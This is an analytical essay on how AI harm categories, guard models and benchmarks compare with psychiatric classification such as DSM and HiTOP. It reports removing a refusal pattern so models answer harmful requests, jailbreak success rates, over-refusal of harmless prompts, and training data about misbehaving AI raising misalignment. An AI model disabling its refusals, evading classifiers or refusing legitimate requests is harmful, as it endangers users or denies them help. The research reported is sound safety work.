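A benchmark can't reveal that a hazard is missing from a model's training list if the benchmark omits it too. AILuminate, for example, tests only the hazards in its standard. MLCommons, which runs it, also worries that developers will train for the test. Its rules forbid them to study the topics in its hazard categories and tune a model to refuse questions about them, and a developer who breaks the rules can face a permanent ban. The rules show that MLCommons takes the risk seriously, but they aren't evidence that any developer has done this.

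### Unlisted harms and needless refusals

The best test of whether safety training extends to unlisted harms would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with a given harm category in its safety training and one without, and compare them on that category. Most of the available evidence is less direct.

Some evidence suggests that models do worse on harms that nobody has tested for. GPT-5's stereotypes about caste may be an example, since the widely used bias test BBQ doesn't cover caste. But the results of the two tests aren't directly comparable, because BBQ lets a model answer that there isn't enough information and the caste test did not. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found a clearer contrast when they studied prejudice against African American English. Training with human feedback had reduced the prejudice that models expressed openly about Black people, but not their prejudice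 against the dialect.

Other experiments suggest that models learn something more general than a list of harm categories. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that refusals depended on a single pattern of internal activity. When they removed the pattern, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, whatever the subject. Tom Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several independent patterns that could each control refusal. The mechanism is therefore more complicated than a single pattern, but it still doesn't look like a separate rule for each category.

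These results support only a rough pattern. Models probably handle an unlisted harm, such as a new kind of fraud, fairly well when it resembles a listed one. They are more likely to fail when the request looks ordinary, such as a request to judge a speaker of a dialect.

Training on named categories can also make models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Justin Cui and colleagues (2025) built OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 prompts in ten categories that sound harmful but aren't. Models that refused a larger share of harmful prompts usually refused more of these too. A nurse who asks about a fatal dose may therefore get less help from a model that does well on a safety test.

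Better training data can reduce this trade-off. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained classifiers on a written list of what was forbidden and allowed, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. In automated tests, the success rate of attempts to trick the model fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of real users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. HaloGuard uses the same approach, and nearly half of its training examples are harmless prompts that sit close to a harmful category. But this approach helps only at the boundaries of categories that somebody has already defined. OR-Bench has the same limit because it also starts from a list of categories.

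### Looping effects

People can also change because of the category they are in. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. Patients can learn about a diagnosis and start to act differently, whereas a quark behaves the same whatever physicists call it. Experts then study the changed patients and revise the description, which affects the next patients.

Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality disorder. Around 1970, psychiatrists knew of very few cases. Then *Sybil*, a bestselling book about one patient, was published, and DSM-III listed the disorder as a diagnosis. By the late 1980s there were thousands of cases. Hacking wrote that patients at first had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Some of the increase must have come from doctors who had started to look for the disorder, and some therapists probably suggested symptoms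 to their patients. These causes are hard to separate from the patients' own response to the label.

People who use online platforms respond to categories too. Many TikTok users write "unalive" instead of "kill" because they think the platform will hide posts about suicide. If the platform adds the new word to its filter, users can invent another. This is a loop, but users change their wording to avoid a penalty and don't come to see themselves differently.

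"AI psychosis" is more likely to have the effect Hacking described, because it is a label for people and has been in the news. Somebody who reads about it may reinterpret their own long conversations with a chatbot, and then seek help sooner or worry for no reason. OpenAI's category of emotional reliance can hardly affect users this way if they don't know it applies to them.

Developers also respond to categories by training for the harms that a benchmark scores. Failure rates then fall, and the organisers write harder prompts. This resembles teaching to the test more than Hacking's loop, because the benchmark classifies the developer's product rather than the developer.

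Hacking's idea of loops may fit the models themselves better. He allowed for loops in which people don't know the label. A young child who has never heard the word "hyperactive" may still behave differently in a classroom that adults have redesigned for hyperactive children. Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI systems. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models on extra documents about badly behaved AI, and the models behaved worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the share of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The models were small, and the researchers chose how many documents to add, so the experiment doesn't show how much a published list of AI harms affects a commercial model.

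## Alternatives to a fixed list of categories

Developers who train and test on a fixed list tend to miss the harms it leaves out, and each change to the list makes old figures harder to compare with new ones. Some developers and psychiatrists want to rely less on fixed lists and more on alternatives, mainly written policies that a model reads each time it judges a message, scales, continuous revision, and general principles. Each alternative deals with a real fault of fixed lists, but some make it harder for outsiders to compare two systems, or the same system in two years, which they need to do.

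### Policies that a model reads at run time

Most guard models learn their categories during training. A developer who uses Llama Guard can switch off one of its 14 categories, but has to retrain the model to restructure the list. Newer guard models take a written policy as input along with the message. A chess website could add a sentence to its policy saying that attacks on chess players count as hate, and the model should apply the new rule to the next message.

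OpenAI released a model of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. It reads the policy, reasons about whether the message breaks it, and returns a verdict with an explanation. OpenAI tested it by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger version passed 46% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5, a much more general model. The test is hard because a model that got 86% of the individual labels right would pass only 47% of the time, assuming five policies and independent errors.

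The main drawbacks are the time and computing power the model needs to reason about every message. OpenAI said it uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs this reasoning. It also acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks.

*SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model from the Chinese company Ant Group that also judges images. The model checks content against each rule in the policy, then reports whether the content is safe and, if not, which rule it breaks. A fast mode skips the written reasoning. To get the model to follow the policy instead of memorising which content is usually harmful, the developers took an example, changed the rule by adding an exemption or widening its scope, and relabelled the example under the new rule. In their own test with changing rules, the model was right 74%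 of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

A model that follows its policy closely may label harmful content safe because the policy doesn't mention it. If a developer forgets to write a rule about self-harm, for example, the filter could miss that content. Fixed lists have gaps too, but a specialist team has usually spent months looking for them.

#### The same images under five policies

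Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tested how well models adapt when the policy changes. They took harmful images and used an image editor to make a safe version of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the same 62 pairs under five policies. The share of images labelled unsafe ranges from 0% under the most permissive policy, which allows even an image of self-harm, to 59% under the strictest, which forbids images of a kiss.

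The researchers also trained a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The table shows the results for ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy the correct answers. Scores for policy 1 are the percentage of correct answers. The others are F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe images the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

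| | Policy 1 (most permissive) | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| Trained on policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on policy 4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
| Trained on policy 5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |

The model trained on policy 1 learned to call every image safe, which is correct under that policy, so its collapse on the other policies is not very surprising. In the table, training on policy 5 lowered the score on policy 1 by seven points and on policy 2 by about one, and slightly raised the scores on policies 3 and 4, although Piao and colleagues also describe "severe" drops in this case. Training on policy 4 caused a larger drop, of 12 points on policy 5. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct verdicts, mostly changed the scores much less.

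The results without extra training are more worrying, because the model seems to have relied mainly on the standard of harm it had already learned rather than on the policy it was given. Under policy 1 it flagged more than half the images, although that policy allows them all. Under policy 5 it scored 70, but a model that called every image unsafe would score about 74, because 59% of the images are unsafe.

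Specialised guard models did no better. QwenGuard-7B scored 85 on the benchmark that matches its training data, but averaged 33 across the five policies. Piao and colleagues' best model averaged 49.4, compared with 48.7 for the general-purpose model they started from, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few images.

#### Comparing two filters

If two companies write their own policies, the numbers of images flagged for each are hard to interpret without reading those policies. A filter that applied each policy perfectly to these same images would flag none of them for one company and 59% for another.

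But an outsider who can run both companies' models can give them the same policy and the same messages, which isn't possible with two fixed lists whose categories don't match. A company can also apply last year's policy to this year's messages, which makes double coding much easier. This works only if the company publishes the exact policy and keeps the model fixed. The model also has to follow the policy, and the evidence so far suggests that models often don't.

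### Scales instead of categories

A person with four symptoms of depression and a person with five may be almost equally ill, but only the second can get the diagnosis. In a comment in Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the 'bible' of psychiatry, unveiled* (2026), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María points out that people who fall just short of the required number may not get the care they need. Dimensional diagnosis avoids this by recording how much of a problem someone has.

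A graded scale can replace separate categories, as it does for alcohol in DSM-5. The manual merged alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence into one disorder, which clinicians grade by counting how many of 11 symptoms a person has. Two or three symptoms count as mild, four or five as moderate, and six or more as severe. The scale still has a threshold, because a person with only one symptom is not diagnosed with the disorder.

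Roman Kotov and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) in 2017. Its developers use statistics on data from large groups of people to find which symptoms tend to occur together. Low mood and constant worry often do, so HiTOP puts them under "distress". Phobias and panic go under "fear". Distress and fear also tend to occur together, so both belong to a broader group called "internalising".

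Under the DSM, a woman with depression, generalised anxiety and post-traumatic stress has three disorders. HiTOP would give her a high score for distress, with more detailed scores below it. That might avoid some of the kind of disagreement over overlapping disorders seen in the DSM-5 field trials.

The evidence for scales is fairly strong. Kristian Markon and colleagues (2011) pooled 58 studies and found that measuring mental health problems on a continuous scale raised reliability by 15% and validity by 37%. Much of this gain is expected, because sorting people into two groups discards information about the differences within each group. HiTOP also has limits. It shows which symptoms occur together but not why, and it can't include a symptom that nobody asked about.

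#### Why psychiatrists keep the categories

The committee planning the next DSM accepts that many symptoms vary by degree, but says that "clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options". Its chair, Maria Oquendo, makes the same point on the American Psychiatric Association's podcast *Mental Health Pathfinders*. A doctor decides whether the patient has a disorder and chooses the treatment on that basis.

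This is a good reason to have thresholds, but a weaker reason to record only which side of the threshold a patient is on. Doctors measure blood pressure on a scale and still decide whether to prescribe a drug. A scale for psychiatric symptoms would also let them use one threshold for talking therapy and a higher one for medication. The practical objection, that a full set of scores takes time to collect and interpret, is harder to answer. According to Scientific American's *Psychiatrists plan to overhaul the mental health bible*, even Watts, who helped develop HiTOP, has "some misgivings" about how a dimensional system would work in practice.

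The classification of personality disorders shows how hard it is to give up categories. *The role of identity in the DSM-5 classification of personality disorders* lists the arguments for replacing them, including that there were 256 ways to qualify for borderline personality disorder and that the most common personality diagnosis was the residual one. The paper calls the case compelling and attributes the American Psychiatric Association board's 2012 decision to keep the categories to "political controversies". The WHO did replace them in ICD-11, where a clinician diagnoses personality disorder in general and grades it as mild, moderate or severe.

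A manual can also present both approaches side by side. DSM-5 included the rejected personality model in Section III, and *Editorial Perspective*, a paper on the next DSM, proposes a similar parallel model for autism, ADHD and related conditions.

#### Severity scales for AI harms

Some moderation systems, including Google's, grade the severity of content. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates text from 0 to 7 in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

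Scales can help outsiders. For example, two companies could use the same scale and publish how many of every 100,000 messages fall at each level.

| Severity | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 300 |
| Medium | 200 | 180 |
| High | 50 | 60 |
| Blocked | 250 (medium and high) | 540 (all three) |

At medium severity and above, A has 250 messages and B has 240, but B blocks more messages because its threshold is stricter. If the companies published only the number of blocked messages, B would seem to have more than twice as much abuse as A. With the full figures, a reader can correct for this, and could do the same if B changed its threshold from one year to the next.

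The correction works only if both companies rate messages the same way, but the two experts who rated the severity of AI incidents for MIT agreed poorly. A scale also can't show whether a 4 for hate is as bad as a 4 for self-harm. HiTOP's developers can test which symptoms belong together, but most AI severity scales use levels that somebody simply defined.

Scales can also turn back into categories. In the late 1990s, researchers in Ireland devised a ten-level scale for images of child sexual abuse. English courts, which probably didn't need ten levels to choose a sentence, adopted a five-level version in 2002 and have used three categories since 2014.

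### Continuous revision

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the future of the DSM. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) presents them as a proposed roadmap, and the association has not set a date for the next edition. Its committee wants an online manual that changes as evidence arrives, instead of a new book every 10 or 12 years, and wants each assessment to cover four domains.

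| Domain | What the clinician would record for this patient |
|---|---|
| Contextual factors | Low income, a threatened job, physical abuse in childhood, irritable bowel syndrome |
| Biological factors | An overactive amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, on a scan |
| Diagnoses | Prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder, each with its severity |
| Features that cut across diagnoses | Anxiety |

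The biological entry would be blank for most patients today because, as the committee accepts, Alzheimer's disease is the only psychiatric condition with a biological marker good enough for routine diagnosis. The diagnosis domain is more flexible than the current manual because a clinician who knows little about a patient could record just "psychosis" and add a specific disorder later.

The committee also proposes a new name, the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual, which would keep the initials DSM. The word "statistical" in the current name dates from when hospitals used the manual to count their patients. Psychiatric Times' *New Name, New Path for Psychiatry* (2026) reported the change in June as if it were settled.

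#### Patients on the committees

The committee says it will hold focus groups with patients and carers. KVIA, a Texas television station, reports that people with experience of a diagnosis will sit on the association's committees and help write the descriptions. *Why Should People with Lived Experience Be Included in the DSM Revision* proposes at least two such members in every work group and a separate committee made up entirely of them. That would let patients help decide the criteria as well as comment on them.

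In *Revising the DSM-VI*, people with lived experience from eight countries, including India, Peru and Zimbabwe, warn that the DSM revision may strengthen a biological view of distress while leaving its social and political causes unaddressed.

#### Awais Aftab's criticisms

Writing in Psychiatry at the Margins, Awais Aftab, a psychiatrist in Ohio, welcomes much of the plan but calls the omission of psychological factors from its four domains "an inexcusable oversight". Therapists use these factors, such as personality traits or how a patient forms relationships, to plan treatment. He also thinks the committee's idea of a dimension, which mostly means adding up symptoms, is too simple. HiTOP's researchers, by contrast, check that the symptoms on each scale belong together and differ from those on other scales. He would include HiTOP in the manual's appendix.

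The committee expects to use existing "unspecified" codes for broad diagnoses such as psychosis. Aftab asks it to keep the word "unspecified" out of the names of these diagnoses, because unspecified categories had an almost second-class status in earlier editions of the manual.

Aftab also objects that the manual makes all its diagnoses look equally well founded. Schizophrenia has far more evidence behind it than disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, the childhood diagnosis that did badly in the field trials, but readers can't tell this from the manual. He suggests summarising the evidence for each diagnosis, including how well doctors agree on it. AI practice is slightly ahead here, because OpenAI publishes accuracy figures for each of its moderation categories.

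Another critic, writing in Psychiatric Times in July 2026, thinks the whole plan misses the main problem, which is that nobody has shown that most of the diagnoses are valid. More frequent updates alone would not solve that.

#### Studies that straddle two versions

The committee expects updates "likely on an annual basis", according to passages from its main paper that Andy (2026) posted on a patients' forum in *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*. Nitin Gogtay, a vice-chair, said on the association's podcast that the committee still had to work out how often to update without "undue disruption".

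If a drug trial recruits patients with depression for three years and the diagnostic criteria are updated annually, the criteria could change twice before the last patient joins. MDLinx's *The DSM is getting a makeover* (2026) quotes an anonymous therapist on Reddit who worries that successive studies could use different criteria. That source is weak, but Dalal and Sivakumar reported in 2009 that two leading experts on psychiatric classification, Jablensky and Kendell, thought frequent revisions might hold back research and damage psychiatry's credibility.

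Researchers can avoid mixing criteria by using one version of the diagnostic manual throughout a trial. But doctors may be using a different definition by the time the trial ends. Psychiatric Times (2026) points out that the link between a drug and the diagnosis in its trial becomes "locked in time", even if the diagnosis is later removed from the manual.

*The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* reports Allen Frances's argument that modest changes in DSM-IV, such as adding Asperger's disorder and bipolar II disorder, had significant consequences that nobody expected. Small changes can also add up. If ten annual updates each increased the number of patients who qualify for a diagnosis by 2%, the total would rise by about 22%, although no single update would look important.

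Insurers may also react to an update. After geneticists found the cause of Rett syndrome, the American Psychiatric Association removed it from DSM-5, and some American insurers then stopped paying to treat psychiatric symptoms in people with the syndrome.

The DSM's existing system suggests that continuous revision may be slow. PsychiatryOnline's *Process for Updating DSM-5 is Up and Running* reported that the online portal received few proposals in its first year, and those were minor.

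An outsider could still compare diagnoses from different years if the association dated every version, kept the old ones available and estimated the effect of each change. This would take more work than with one large revision every decade. For AI companies, though, annual updates with published reasons would often improve on changes without version numbers, like those Jigsaw made to Perspective.

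### Principles instead of lists

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them.

| Value | What it asks of the model |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what people want and help them pursue it |
| Harm minimisation | Respect firm safety limits and consider foreseeable consequences |
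| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is uncertain |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Care | Consider the people affected, follow relevant norms and do reliable work |

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models are taking more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This is the best argument for principles over a fixed list of categories. For example, ChatGPT users were becoming emotionally reliant on it before OpenAI had a test for that. A model that understood "care" and "human agency" might have handled some of those conversations better, even without a category for emotional reliance.

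OpenAI's new values serve more to guide a model's judgment where the rules don't settle a question than to replace the rules. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts for *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that neither the firm prohibitions nor the basic order of whose instructions come first had changed. Most of what OpenAI retired was detailed guidance on style, though Mowshowitz objects that this included instructions to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI has also kept its other lists, including the moderation categories and the Preparedness Framework.

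The new Spec contains a revised list of sources of risk. The old list consisted of misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new one consists of manipulation by third parties, failures originating with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. OpenAI has therefore merged misaligned goals with execution errors and split harmful instructions by who gives them. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, for example, the new list classes the cause as a failure originating with the model, whether the agent made a mistake or was pursuing a goal of its own. Mowshowitz would keep misaligned goals and execution errors separate and also split harmful instructions, which would make four categories.

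#### Testing a value

The five values often conflict. The Spec discusses a user who wants to send an angry email and may regret it. The model can raise this possibility, but it should not let its prediction override the user's decision. Raters might disagree about whether a warning before the draft is caring or patronising. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader how to handle hard cases like this one.

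Testers also can't measure how often a model fails to uphold a value until they decide what counts as failure. To compare two companies' models on "care", they would have to write a set of situations and describe good and bad answers to each. This would be another benchmark, with its own gaps and thresholds. Without one, a company can defend almost any answer by appealing to a different value.

American psychiatry moved in the opposite direction in 1980, when DSM-III replaced short descriptions with explicit criteria so that doctors would agree more often. Some psychiatrists now want to partly reverse that change. *The DSM needs more than revision* proposes starting with only broad categories and basing the rest of the assessment on a conversation about the patient's circumstances and needs. That may suit a patient who sees the same doctor for months, but it would be a poor way to count patients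 across a country.

OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The company dates each version of the Spec, so outsiders can compare the 2025 and 2026 texts line by line. To find out whether the models behave differently, they would have to give both years' models the same situations and grade the answers by the same rules.
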